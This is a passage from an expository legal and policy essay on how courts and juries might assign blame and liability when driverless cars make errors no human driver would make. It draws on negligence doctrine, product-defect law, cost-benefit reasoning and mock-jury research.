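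If people judge machine errors more harshly because they cannot see how a machine could go wrong, an explanation should help. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), cited in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), found that people quickly lost trust in an automated aid after seeing it err, and that explaining why it made errors increased their trust. In the 2026 paper's own study of human and AI tutors, one student attributed an AI's marking mistake to its limited memory, and another attributed a human's to ordinary fallibility. These are only two remarks, but most people can explain any human mistake by ordinary fallibility, while engineers usually have to explain a machine's.

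*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that explaining a system does little for trust if the system performs poorly. An explanation might also hurt the company in a lawsuit by revealing that it knew about the weakness.

The explanation that best fits non-human errors is that people imagine a human in control. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, published by PAVE, a coalition that educates the public about automated vehicles, reports findings by De Freitas and colleagues on crashes that were not the driverless car's fault. People noticed that the person in the car was not driving, imagined that person having more control, and concluded that with that control the person would have done more to avoid the crash. They held the driverless car's company more liable than the driver or manufacturer of an ordinary car. People who did not trust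 driverless cars were more likely to reason this way.

If people imagine a human driver doing better even when the car did nothing wrong, they should find this easier when the car makes a mistake that a human would have avoided. They would also be right that a human would have done better, which should increase the blame. However, De Freitas and colleagues did not compare errors that no human would make with ordinary ones.

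*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* cites an experiment in which a car's own errors damaged trust more than problems caused by other drivers or the road, so people do take some account of fault. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai found that people hold the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than taxi passengers because they expect the occupants to foresee what might happen if they use such a car, not because they think the occupants have more control. This finding concerns blame of the occupant, not the company, so it doesn't refute De Freitas and colleagues, but it does show that beliefs about control don't explain every judgment.

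Dislike of corporations is the weakest explanation. The judges blamed the driverless taxi more even though the same company was the defendant in both versions. Stojilović and colleagues asked about the taxi company separately, and its blame averaged 68 out of 100 when the car drove itself and 35 when the company employed a human driver. A fixed dislike of companies would have added about the same amount in both cases. The company seems instead to take the blame that would otherwise have gone to a driver. The car's programmer (71) and manufacturer (66) also got a lot of blame, whereas the human driver's instructor got only 21.

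People also blamed parties other than corporations. Participants in *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* put a lot of blame on the government, and those in Stojilović and colleagues' experiment blamed even the injured victim a little more when the other car was driverless (26 versus 21). Dislike of corporations also doesn't explain why people would blame strange errors more than ordinary ones, unless they assume that a company that missed something so obvious must have been cutting corners.

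Any extra blame may also depend on how little people know. Stojilović and colleagues first gave participants a deliberately vague account of the crash, and blame averaged 64 for the car and 60 for the taxi driver. They then revealed five facts, which varied at random:

- whether the driver wanted the crash;
- whether the driver caused it intentionally;
- whether it was foreseeable;
- whether the driver was good at driving;
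- whether the driver tried to prevent it.

Average blame rose to about 73, and the difference between the car and the human disappeared. Some of those facts are unrealistic, since real cars do not want to crash. Still, a jury hears far more detail than a vague paragraph contains, which may shrink the extra blame.

The last of the five facts, that people gave less blame to a driver, human or machine, who had tried to prevent the crash, bears on non-human errors. A car that brakes too late for a child visibly attempts to avoid the crash, while a car that drives between cones without slowing down makes no attempt because its software never detected anything to avoid. A non-human error could therefore attract more blame simply because it looks like indifference, and a distracted human who did the same would look just as bad.

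### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would vary both the type of error and the type of driver. Some participants would judge an error that people often make, and others an error that almost no attentive person would make. Half of each group would read that a human was driving, and half that the car was driving itself. The injury, the victim's behaviour and the defendant would be the same in every version.

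The table shows two ways it could turn out, with invented blame ratings out of 100.

| | Human driver | Driverless car | Extra blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| Non-human error, if only easiness matters | 75 | 83 | 8 |
| Non-human error, if people hold strangeness against the machine | 75 | 95 | 20 |

Every driver gets more blame for the non-human error, so the question is whether the machine's extra blame over a human driver also grows. In the last row it rises from 8 points to 20, so 12 points of blame come from the machine failing in a way that a human would not.

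It is hard to write a believable human version of such an experiment. Anyone who reads that a sober, attentive woman drove slowly between a line of cones and into roadworks will suspect that she was looking at her phone, and will blame her for that. An experiment could instead describe a single crash involving a driverless car and vary what participants learn about it. Some would read that 95 out of 100 human drivers would have avoided the crash, and others that only 50 would have. Independently, some would read that 95 out of 100 other driverless cars would have avoided it, and others that only 50 would have. If blame rises with the human figure while the figure for other driverless cars stays the same, then people are blaming the car for driving worse than a human, and not just for driving worse than other driverless cars.

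Either version needs many participants, because a difference between two differences is harder to measure than a single difference. If each participant judges one crash and strangeness adds a fifth of the typical spread in answers, researchers would need about 3,100 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Franklin and colleagues had 317 in their larger study, and Zhang and colleagues had 200 in the experiment that varied the amount of warning, although asking each person about several crashes reduces the number needed.

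No published experiment seems to have varied both the type of driver and whether the error was one that a human plainly would not make. Franklin and colleagues varied the type of driver and the difficulty of the situation, while Zhang and colleagues varied the type of driver and the amount of warning. The largest related project is a South Korean experiment registered by Cho and colleagues (2026) as *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* and completed in March 2026. In it, 6,200 people acted as judges and watched short animations of night-time crashes. Each participant divided the fault and set damages for pain and suffering in six cases. The registration includes the design but no results.

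Cho and colleagues vary whether the driverless car has the latest safety technology, such as an infrared camera that might have prevented the crash, and whether it predicts and avoids accidents better than human drivers or only as well. These comparisons should show how much more people blame a machine when it could have done better than a human. A non-human error is the opposite case, in which a human could have done better than the machine.

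## Could a driverless car use the excuses that human drivers use?

Participants in the experiments could blame a driver for any reason, but real jurors have to apply a legal standard, which is negligence in an ordinary case against a human driver. Negligence law excuses some crashes, usually because a careful person had no warning or no time to react. These excuses would help a driverless car less often than a person, since software does not panic or fall ill. They would rarely cover an error that human drivers don't make, because they protect careful people who had bad luck, and a careful person would not have made that error.

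### The reasonable person

*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) quotes the classic definition of negligence, which an English court gave in 1856. The definition compares the defendant with a reasonable person and covers careless acts as well as omissions. The modern American version comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. According to the extract in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, the main factors are the likelihood and severity of the foreseeable harm and the burden of preventing it.

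The law does not lower the standard of care for people who find it hard to meet. Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, traces this to *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which the court rejected the argument that it was unfair to hold a man of low intelligence to the ordinary standard. In *Roberts v. Ring* (Minnesota, 1919), the court held a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing liable for running over a seven-year-old boy, because a reasonable driver could have stopped. English judges held a learner driver to the same standard in 1971, after she hit a lamp post and injured the man teaching her.

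A company could truthfully say that its software has trouble interpreting an unusual row of cones, but that excuse is much like Menlove's. The Restatement makes some allowance for physical disability, so courts compare a blind pedestrian with a reasonable blind pedestrian. But someone who cannot see well enough to drive is careless to drive at all, and by the same reasoning a car that cannot recognise cones should stay off roads where cones are likely.

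It is less settled whether negligence law applies to a machine's driving. Sartor and colleagues point out that carelessness is a state of mind, which only people have, although a court can compare what a car did with what a careful driver would have done. In December 2017 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, began to change lanes in San Francisco, moved back and clipped a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson. Police blamed Nilsson for overtaking unsafely. He sued GM and alleged that the car itself had driven negligently, even though a person was in the driver's seat. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, thinks this was probably the first such claim in an American court. GM settled, so no judge ruled on it.

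### Emergencies, blackouts and bad luck

The best-known excuse is the sudden emergency. Under the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CACI No. 452. Sudden Emergency* (2025), a driver is not negligent if someone suddenly and unexpectedly seemed to be in immediate danger, the driver had not caused the emergency, and the driver responded as a reasonably careful person would have, even if another choice would have turned out safer. The instruction applies only if the driver had at least two possible courses of action after noticing the danger.

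The sudden emergency excuse rests on how fear and lack of time affect human judgment. One court, quoted in the notes to the California instruction, limited it to dangers so sudden that they take away a driver's "power of using reasonable judgment". *The Sudden Emergency Doctrine in Florida* quotes another court's view that people in this position act largely on "impulse or instinct". In a 1957 Louisiana case that Casey cites, the court said that a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and cannot detect danger in advance as a radar machine can.

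A driverless car does not panic, so panic cannot excuse its choices. It does need some time to react, though less than a person, and the same physics limits how quickly it can brake.

Abbott gives the example of a driver doing 40 mph on a dry road when a child runs out 150 feet ahead. A person who takes a second and a half to react travels 88 feet before braking and needs roughly another 76 feet to stop with firm braking, for a total of 164 feet, so the car would hit the child at about 17 mph. Abbott supposes that an automated car could stop in about 100 feet, which would leave it about 0.4 seconds to react if it braked equally hard. A jury might forgive the human driver, but a driverless car that took 164 feet to stop could not use human reaction time as an excuse. If the child had run out only 60 feet ahead, neither could have stopped in time, and the company would have as good an excuse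 as the human driver.

Sudden incapacity excuses a driver who loses control because of an unforeseeable illness. In *Hammontree v. Jenner*, a 1971 California case, a man with epilepsy had a seizure while driving and crashed through the wall of a bicycle shop, injuring one of its owners. He had not had a seizure for more than a decade, and the jury found for him. The injured woman had argued that drivers, like makers of defective products, should pay whether or not they were careless. The appeal court refused to extend that rule to drivers.

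A driverless car can have something like a blackout, such as when its computer loses power or mud covers a sensor. For a person, the excuse of a blackout depends on having had no warning, so someone who has blacked out before and drives anyway may well be negligent. Engineers know that components fail, which is why they install backups. A company could therefore use this excuse only for a failure it had no reason to expect, and probably only once, since the first failure would be a warning about the rest of the fleet.

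An unavoidable accident is a crash that happens without anyone being negligent, for example because a hidden fault makes the brakes fail. In 1958 the California Supreme Court told judges to stop giving juries a separate instruction on it, because the plaintiff has to prove negligence anyway. The excuse depends on what anyone could have foreseen or prevented, so it applies to machines as well as people. A driverless-car company can use it if a tree falls on the road just in front of the car. When brakes fail, a human driver or a driverless-car company can also blame whoever made them. But if the hidden fault is in the company's own driving software, there may be nobody else to blame.

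### The excuses are narrower than they seem

The law excuses less than people tend to assume. Under the notes to the California instruction, drivers lose the emergency excuse if their own negligence helped to create the emergency. If Koopman is right that a careful driver would have slowed down near the school in Santa Monica, Waymo's fast braking does not fully excuse it.

Colorado courts no longer give jurors a separate instruction about sudden emergencies. CBS News' *Colorado Court Abolishes Accident Emergency Rule* (2013) describes the case that ended it, in which Michael Johnson skidded on an icy patch near Telluride and hit Richard Bedor's car. The judge told the jury that people in a sudden emergency cannot be expected to respond normally, and the jury found for Johnson. In *Bedor v. Johnson*, the Colorado Supreme Court ordered a new trial. According to the law firm Hall & Evans, the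 court reasoned that jurors already have to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done in the circumstances, including any emergency, so a separate instruction might make them think that a lower standard applies.

Many US states also have an assured clear distance rule, which requires drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. At 60 mph on a dry road, with the same reaction time and braking as before, a car needs about 300 feet to stop, and low-beam headlights often do not reveal a pedestrian in dark clothes that far away. Read literally, the rule forbids much normal night driving.

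Courts soften the rule that drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see is clear. In Ohio, drivers break it if they hit something that was ahead of them in their path, was stationary or moving the same way, did not appear suddenly and was reasonably easy to see. A child who runs out from between parked cars appears suddenly, so a driver who hits the child may have an excuse. A row of cones across a lane meets all four conditions, so a driver who hits it has broken the rule.

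Glare is often a weak excuse. In many states, a driver dazzled by the sun has to slow down or stop, and is negligent if they keep driving without being able to see. The taxi driver in Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiment had a better excuse, because the reflection made the road look clear and there was no sign that anything was wrong.

A car with lidar can detect obstacles beyond the reach of its headlights. It could therefore go faster at night than a human driver and still obey the sight-distance rule, but its maker could seldom use darkness as an excuse.

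### Superior skill and common practice

Another rule counts against a machine. Under section 12 of the Restatement (Third), if people have more skill or knowledge than most, courts should consider this when deciding whether they were reasonably careful.

In *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015), the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied this to driving. Dale Cavallino had driven trucks for 31 years when his truck collided with Ronald Dakter's car, which was turning left at a junction. An expert witness said that drivers should cut their speed by a third on wet roads, and that Cavallino had not. The judge told the jury to ask what a reasonable truck driver would have done, given what licensed truck drivers know. The jury put 65% of the fault on Cavallino and 35% on Dakter. Cavallino argued on appeal that the instruction had held him to a higher standard than other drivers. The court disagreed, holding that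 the standard was still ordinary care, which includes using whatever special skill you have. It relied partly on a 1931 decision that applied the same rule to people with "superior perception".

Drivers who have superior perception or skill must use it, and lidar that finds a pedestrian in total darkness is clearly superior perception. No court appears to have extended this rule to a machine, but it would be odd to require a truck driver to use his training and not require a driverless car to use its sensors. The rule covers only abilities the driver actually has, so it would not make a company liable for leaving lidar out.

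Taken together with *Roberts v. Ring*, this means a driverless car gets no allowance for what it does worse than people, such as reading cones, and loses the usual human allowance for what it does better, such as braking. A truck driver with poor eyesight and 31 years' experience is in the same position, so this burden is not unique to machines.

The second rule comes from a shipping case. In 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs should have had them. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Abbott cites a later example from 1974, when Washington State's Supreme Court decided that eye doctors could not use their profession's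 usual practice to excuse a failure to test for glaucoma.

A driverless-car company could not win just by showing that its competitors' cars misread construction zones too. Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, and Hand accepted that it is usually prudent. That evidence would probably help a company whose cars failed at something nobody in the industry knew how to fix.

### Compared with whom?

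All this assumes that a driverless car should be compared with a human driver. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, want legislatures to make that comparison explicit by creating a legal category of "computer driver". Anyone hurt by a computer driver's negligence could then sue the manufacturer for negligence. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, uses a reasonable driver as the standard rather than an average one, which matters because the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

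The best argument for this view is that victims should not lose rights because software was driving. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its passenger is asleep. A court would probably find a human driver negligent just for breaking the traffic law, without studying how the driver's mind worked. Koopman and Widen also think negligence is a cheaper way to settle ordinary crashes than product liability, in which the victim has to show that the product was defective.

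Missouri legislators considered bills in 2026 that would make someone liable for the negligent operation of an autonomous vehicle as well as for its defects. The Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) argues that no evidence yet shows existing law is inadequate, and that courts can adapt it.

Judging software against a human driver is harder than it looks. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an article by an advocate of automated driving, points out that two professional drivers may pass the same parked cars at different speeds without either being wrong. Courts can judge a driver's choice after a crash, but engineers need instructions beforehand, and in hindsight a car could always have been more careful. The article accepts that this objection fails in the Santa Monica case, where the reasons for caution were visible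 in advance. It gives more weight to the risks that companies will avoid complicated streets altogether and that a stricter standard will delay the cars, leaving more of the driving to people who are drunk or tired.

Abbott would first judge a driverless car against a reasonable person, provided that its maker had shown it to be safer than one. Once automation was both safer and practical, he would hold everyone to the standard of a "reasonable computer". If a self-driving Audi hit a child, the jury could consider how quickly a self-driving Volvo stops. People who chose to drive would face the same test, so the driver in the 150-foot example would become liable for not braking like a computer. Abbott accepts that this seems harsh, but notes that the law is already this harsh on below-average drivers, and that it makes no difference to victims what hit them.

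His comparison is practical because it is easier to test what a computer would do than to guess what a reasonable person would have done. It also applies to each crash separately. If self-driving cars were ten times safer than people overall but only half as safe on ice, a person who skidded on black ice could still escape liability, because a computer would probably have skidded too.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, expects courts to use several tests, including whether the system did as well as a competent human driver and whether it did as well as comparable systems, as Morris reported in *Who's liable when a self-driving car collides with another vehicle?* (2020). A court might apply the first test to the system's overall record and not only to the crash in question. Smith also hopes that courts will ask whether the system did better than the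 last one that caused the same harm. He argues that once something has happened, it is foreseeable, and a company whose cars can all learn from one crash should not be able to make the same mistake twice.

Koopman and Widen object to using the overall safety record as a defence. Someone who saves a thousand lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They also imagine cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but whose remaining victims all die because a car rolled through a stop sign. Hardly anyone would accept that result, even though far fewer people would die. The record is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to allow the cars on the road, but it is weak evidence of whether the company was careless in one crash.

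Some legal scholars would assign liability without comparing the car's driving to any standard. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* argues that once driverless vehicles make up a large share of traffic, manufacturers should pay for accidents regardless of fault, because judges and juries will struggle to assess such complex engineering. Casey disagrees, because the cars record their crashes in such detail that a jury can often infer fault without finding the faulty line of code.

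*Just Strict Liability* argues that it is a failure towards others to hand a task that requires care for them to something that cannot perceive or act as a human would, even when that choice is reasonable. Whoever makes it should therefore pay for the harm. Of these proposals, this comes closest to treating a machine's strangeness as a reason for liability in itself.

### One row of cones, different answers

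Suppose a driverless car drives in daylight between the cones closing a freeway lane and breaks a road worker's leg. Its fleet has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. The table compares this crash with a version of Abbott's example in which a driverless car from the same fleet takes 164 feet to stop, as a human driver would, and hits the child.

| Comparator | Car drives between cones and hits a worker | Car brakes as slowly as a person and hits a child |
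|---|---|---|
| Reasonable human driver | At fault | Probably not at fault |
| Reasonable machine | At fault if other driverless cars avoid cones | At fault if other driverless cars stop in 100 feet |
| Fleet's overall record | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| Improvement since the last similar crash | Not at fault the first time, at fault if it happens again | Not at fault the first time, at fault if it happens again |

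The reasonable human driver standard is harshest in the case of the cones, but it would be just as harsh on a person who drove between them. The law condemns the error because a competent person would have avoided it, so the machine receives no extra blame for being a machine. The superior-skill rule could change the answer in the second crash, since a car able to brake faster than a person would have to do so.

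Non-human errors could be judged much less harshly if driverless cars are compared with other machines, because such errors may be normal for a machine. Abbott leaves open whether the reasonable computer should match the industry's customary, average or safest technology. If three out of four fleets misread cones, the customary standard would excuse a car that did so, but the safest-technology standard would not. *The T.J. Hooper* is a reason not to let custom decide. If every fleet misread cones, even the safest-technology standard would excuse the error, and the worker would lose a case he would have won against a human driver.

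Judged by the fleet's overall safety record, both crashes are excusable, and so would be almost any other until the fleet became more dangerous than human drivers. Smith does not suggest relying on that record alone.

His improvement test applies to Waymo's construction-zone incidents. Six of its cars entered closed zones in Phoenix in April, and Waymo had not yet installed its fix when seven others drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. If one of the seven had hit a worker, Waymo would have found it very hard to show that its cars had improved since April. It could have replied that a closed ramp in Phoenix and a coned-off lane in California were different problems for the software, and the case might then have depended on how broadly the court defined "the same mistake."

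## When does an unusual failure count as a product defect?

A road worker injured in a crash with a driverless car has no driver to sue. He can sue the company that runs the car for negligence, or the manufacturer for selling a defective product. American lawyers have seldom needed the second kind of claim after an ordinary crash. Marchant and Bazzi's *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* reports that between 5,000 and 12,000 negligence claims over car crashes concluded each year from 2000, compared with fewer than 200 product liability claims against vehicle makers, and later fewer than 50. Bryant Walker Smith (2017) expects the industry to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of crash costs. Driverless cars should crash less, but when one causes a crash, there is usually nobody outside the industry to pay.

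A plaintiff in a product case has to prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability recognises three types of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit, such as a badly soldered circuit board. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a risk. A design defect is present in every unit. Because all the cars in a fleet run the same program, a claim about a strange driving error will nearly always be a design defect claim.

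Lawyers call this strict liability, meaning liability without fault, but Casey thinks the name doesn't fit design defects. A court that finds a design "not reasonably safe" comes close to finding that somebody should have designed it better.

The company that built the car may not have written its software. Rustad (2023), in *Products Liability for Software Defects in Driverless Cars*, points out that software companies use their licences to disclaim warranties and cap damages. A pedestrian hit by the car would not have agreed to the licence. Rustad proposes making these companies strictly liable for dangerously defective driving code. Marchant and Bazzi expect plaintiffs to sue both the carmaker and the software company and leave them to divide the damages.

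Plaintiffs can try to show that the car was less safe than people expect, that defects usually cause this kind of crash, or that a better design was available. An error that no attentive human driver would make supports all three arguments, but some more than others.

### What people expect of a car

Some states still use the consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, given "the ordinary knowledge common to the community". Jurors can apply this test to a non-human error without an engineer's help, because they already know, for example, that a car should not drive into a closed road. Marchant and Bazzi similarly argue that few jurors would expect a properly working driverless car to break a traffic law and cause a crash.

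Ordinary knowledge is much less useful in closer cases. Jurors know that a car should try to stop for a child, but they don't know whether a car with lidar should have been able to avoid her altogether or only slow to 6 mph before hitting her. They would need an expert to tell them, and the test's main advantage is that it doesn't require one.

Carmakers can reply that the consumer-expectations test is unsuitable for technology that a typical consumer does not understand, such as driving software. A federal appeals court took this view of the test in *Montag v. Honda* (1996). But a juror who thinks the car should have stayed out of the roadworks is judging where the car went, not how its software works. This rebuttal is good enough when a car drives through cones or a red light, but it is weaker when the car must make a trade-off, such as how much to slow down beside parked cars.

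Expectations can also fall. After the freeway incidents of 2026, a company might argue that ordinary people now expect driverless cars to have trouble with cones. Cigarette makers have benefited from similar reasoning. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, reasons that once a smoker has been adequately warned about cancer, getting cancer does not violate the smoker's expectations. He suggests that an adequate warning about the remaining risk of crashes could protect the makers of driverless cars too.

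Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a warning would help the manufacturer. It would reach the car's buyer but not a road worker. Under the Restatement, a warning is also no substitute for a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have adopted. And a company that tells everyone its cars are dangerous will find it harder to persuade customers or jurors that they are safer than human drivers.

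### When the crash is the evidence

Plaintiffs do not always have to show what was wrong with the product. Under section 3 of the same Restatement, a jury may infer a defect if the incident "was of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect" and other causes do not fully explain it. Negligence law has an older version of this idea called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic English case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a window onto a passer-by, who did not have to show how anyone had been careless.

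The inference matters because the alternative, having experts trace a crash to its cause in millions of lines of code, is expensive. Walker Smith warns that the cost could keep people with minor injuries from bringing claims. Casey replies that software has killed people before, and nobody had to find the faulty line of code to establish fault.

An unusual failure can itself be evidence of a defect if other causes are unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that out of every 100 crashes in which a driverless car drives into a closed lane, 90 come from a defect in the driving system and 10 from something else, such as a crew that left a gap in the cones. A juror who knows only that the car entered the lane should conclude that a defect probably caused the crash, which is enough in a civil case. Now suppose that out of every 100 crashes in which a driverless car hits someone who ran into the road,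 only 10 come from a defect. The crash alone is then weak evidence of a defect, and the plaintiff needs other evidence.

Marchant and Bazzi expect courts to treat a driverless car's traffic violation as evidence of a defect. They imagine a car that runs a red light because it mistakes a green balloon for a green light. Makers are liable only for foreseeable harm, and the company could honestly say that it never foresaw the balloon. Marchant and Bazzi think a jury would probably make it pay anyway, because it put the car on the road knowing that it might behave dangerously in situations nobody had anticipated. The same reasoning covers most non-human errors, because a company knows that its cars will make some strange mistakes even if it can't predict which ones.

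Casey's version of the doctrine, "robot ipsa loquitur", relies on the cars' logs, which may also show that the other party was at fault. The Cruise car that clipped Oscar Nilsson had abandoned its lane change because a minivan ahead slowed down. Human drivers often abandon lane changes, so that manoeuvre does not suggest a defect as driving through a row of cones does.

### Would a better design have prevented it?

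In most states, the main question is whether there was a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible, safer design that would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost. Lawyers already make this argument about ordinary cars. Trial Magazine, which is written for plaintiffs' lawyers, recommends arguing that a carmaker should have installed crash-avoidance technology because its benefits far outweigh its cost.

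Suppose an additional sensor costs $1,000 per car and would prevent a $10 million loss in one car out of every 5,000. The expected saving is $10 million divided by 5,000, or $2,000 per car. This is twice the sensor's cost, so leaving it out looks unreasonable. If it would prevent the loss in only one car out of every 20,000, the expected saving is $500 and leaving it out looks reasonable. The break-even point is one car in 10,000. Lawyers call this comparison the Hand formula, after the judge who decided the case of the tugs without radios.

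The result depends heavily on the inputs. For example, a robotaxi that drives five times as far as a family car will encounter the dangerous situation about five times as often, which could justify a sensor that the family car doesn't need.

The better design may also be a software change, which costs almost nothing to copy to each car. If teaching the software to recognise an unusual row of cones would cost $2 million and the company has 100,000 cars, the fix would cost $20 per car. The company's failure to make it looks indefensible if the engineers knew which scene to fix. But they may have had a list of 200 odd scenes, each costing $2 million to test and fix, and no way of telling that only one would ever lead to a serious crash.

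| Design change | Cars per $10 million loss prevented | Saving per car | Cost per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor on a family car | 20,000 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Same sensor on a robotaxi | 4,000 | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Software fix for the cones only | 20,000 | $500 | $20 |
| Software fixes for all 200 scenes | 20,000 | $500 | $4,000 |

Marchant and Bazzi worry that a jury will consider only the $20. With hindsight, a plaintiff's expert can nearly always find a few lines of code that would have prevented the crash. This complaint is fair for the green balloon but weaker for cones, because roadworks would be near the top of any sensible list, and Marchant and Bazzi themselves give construction zones as an example of a foreseeable risk. It is weaker still after a first incident, when the company knows which scene to fix and $20 is the right figure.

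The fact that a human would have avoided the cones is of limited help to the plaintiff. It shows that the scene contained enough information to drive safely, but not that anyone could have built a machine to use it. Courts also compare products with others of the same type. When Honda tried to defend its all-terrain vehicles by comparing their safety with that of snowmobiles and motorcycles, courts in Wisconsin and Alaska ruled the comparison out. Marchant and Bazzi infer that the maker of a driverless car could not defend it by pointing to the worse record of human drivers. By the same logic, a plaintiff could not offer a human driver as a better alternative design.

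A competitor's car that handles cones correctly would be much better evidence of a defect. People who sued Toyota over unintended acceleration pointed out that other carmakers had installed systems that let the brake override the accelerator, and Toyota eventually settled for $1.5 billion.

Plaintiffs can have a good design-defect claim even when a human driver would also have crashed. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. Marchant and Bazzi think a human driver would probably not have seen her in time. But the car's lidar reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking. Leaving it on was an obvious alternative. Uber settled quickly, so no jury considered whether the design was defective.

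### A malfunction or a bad decision?

Geistfeld would hold the maker strictly liable if a crash happens because a component breaks or a programmer has made an error. If the system was working as designed, he would judge it by the record of the whole fleet, because one program drives all the cars. According to NYU Law's *Rules of the Road*, he argues that a maker may avoid liability if fleet data show that its cars are at least twice as safe as conventional ones. The maker would also have to warn customers about the remaining risk, which Geistfeld thinks it could do by disclosing what the car costs to insure.

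A car that is twice as safe has half as many crashes per mile. By the insurance institute's figures, Waymo meets that standard overall and in Phoenix but not in San Francisco or Austin. Geistfeld is writing about testing before sale, and these figures come from cars already in service, but they show that the same software could pass or fail depending on which streets a court counted.

Non-human errors are also hard to place in Geistfeld's categories. Waymo gave two possible explanations for the construction-zone incidents. Failing to recognise a closed lane sounds like a malfunction, but giving priority to other freeway hazards sounds like a design decision, which a good fleet record could excuse. Software that learns from examples makes the distinction even less clear, because a model that misreads cones may be doing what it was trained to do, without any mistaken instruction.

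If a driverless car entered a closed lane, plaintiffs would call it a malfunction, and they would have the better argument, since no engineer meant the car to do that. A car that brakes as hard as it can and still hits a child, however, is working as designed. On this reading, Geistfeld's proposal would protect companies from claims over many ordinary crashes but leave them strictly liable for most unusual ones.

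Casey calls a blanket safe harbour for cars that pass a safety threshold "fatally flawed". Marchant and Bazzi think that product liability law does not let a manufacturer defend itself by showing that its product is safer overall. General Motors once sold pickup trucks with fuel tanks on their sides, and argued that they were slightly worse in side impacts but safer in rear-end crashes and overall. Juries ignored this and considered only the type of crash in the case before them. One in Georgia awarded $101 million in punitive damages, although an appeal court later overturned the verdict. Similarly, vaccine makers could not excuse an injury by pointing to all the people their vaccine had protected, and Congress stepped in in 1986 because liability was driving vaccines off the market.

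Geistfeld's supporters might reply that a driving system differs from a fuel tank. If engineers make the software more cautious around cones, it may start braking for a stray cone on a fast road, and only the overall record would show whether the change had helped. But GM's argument was also about a trade-off, since any fuel tank position makes some crashes worse, and that argument did not persuade the juries.

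The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, suggests true strict liability for a driverless future in its report *Driven to Safety* (2017). A claimant would have to prove only that the crash happened and that the company was responsible. Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, also propose a new regime that would make manufacturers pay. Under rules like these, the strangeness of an error would not affect liability, because the manufacturer would pay for ordinary errors too.

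### Will juries be harsher?

Marchant and Bazzi predict that jurors will be especially harsh on driverless cars, and that punitive damages, which punish reckless conduct and come on top of compensation, will be larger and more frequent than in past cases against carmakers. Jurors tend to overestimate the risks of unfamiliar technology, and to judge a company by what was learned after the crash, even when a judge tells them not to. They also react badly when a product that was supposed to keep people safe hurts someone. In one study, people would accept twice the risk of dying from crashes, fires and disease to avoid a small chance that a safety device would kill them.

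Jurors also punish companies for weighing safety improvements against their cost, as in the sensor example. In 1999 a jury ordered GM to pay $4.9 billion, including $4.8 billion in punitive damages, after a drunk driver going 50 to 70 mph rear-ended one of its cars and the people inside were severely burned. GM had rejected a safer fuel tank that would have cost $8.59 more per vehicle. The jurors saw a 1973 memo in which a young GM engineer argued that the improvement was not worth its cost, although there was no evidence that GM had ever based a decision on it.

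In experiments, mock jurors were more likely to award punitive damages, and awarded more, if the company had done a cost-benefit analysis. They awarded more still if the company had put a higher value on human life. A company that left out a $1,000 sensor because it would save only $500 per car might do better in court if it had never done the analysis, which would give companies a bad incentive to avoid analyzing safety decisions.

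Marchant and Bazzi also give reasons for leniency. Jurors may be less inclined to punish a company if they understand that its cars prevent many crashes. Complying with government or industry standards also helps. The largest awards have tended to follow long series of similar crashes, and an update can stop a whole fleet from repeating an error if the company acts quickly enough. Waymo's cars drove into roadworks in the San Francisco Bay Area a month after the incidents in Phoenix.

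Another of their reasons is less convincing. In an experiment, people judged two chemical companies equally reckless, although one had had two accidents in 10,000 trips and the other two in 50,000. Marchant and Bazzi think this tendency to ignore the number of trips will help driverless cars, because they will have few crashes. It may help a small fleet. But a company whose cars have driven 200 million miles will have had many crashes even at a low rate, and jurors who ignore the miles will not recognize that the rate is low.

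The forecast dates from 2020, when driverless cars had produced almost no litigation, so it relies on verdicts about other products, including fuel tanks, weedkiller and baby powder. In several of those cases the jurors believed that the company had hidden a danger. They may be less angry about a strange error that also surprised the company. Judges also often cut the largest awards. The $4.8 billion verdict against GM fell to about $1.1 billion, and a $2 billion verdict over Monsanto's weedkiller fell to $86 million. The extra 29% that Rachlinski and Wistrich's judges awarded against the driverless taxi is a real difference, but far smaller than the sums in the fuel-tank cases.

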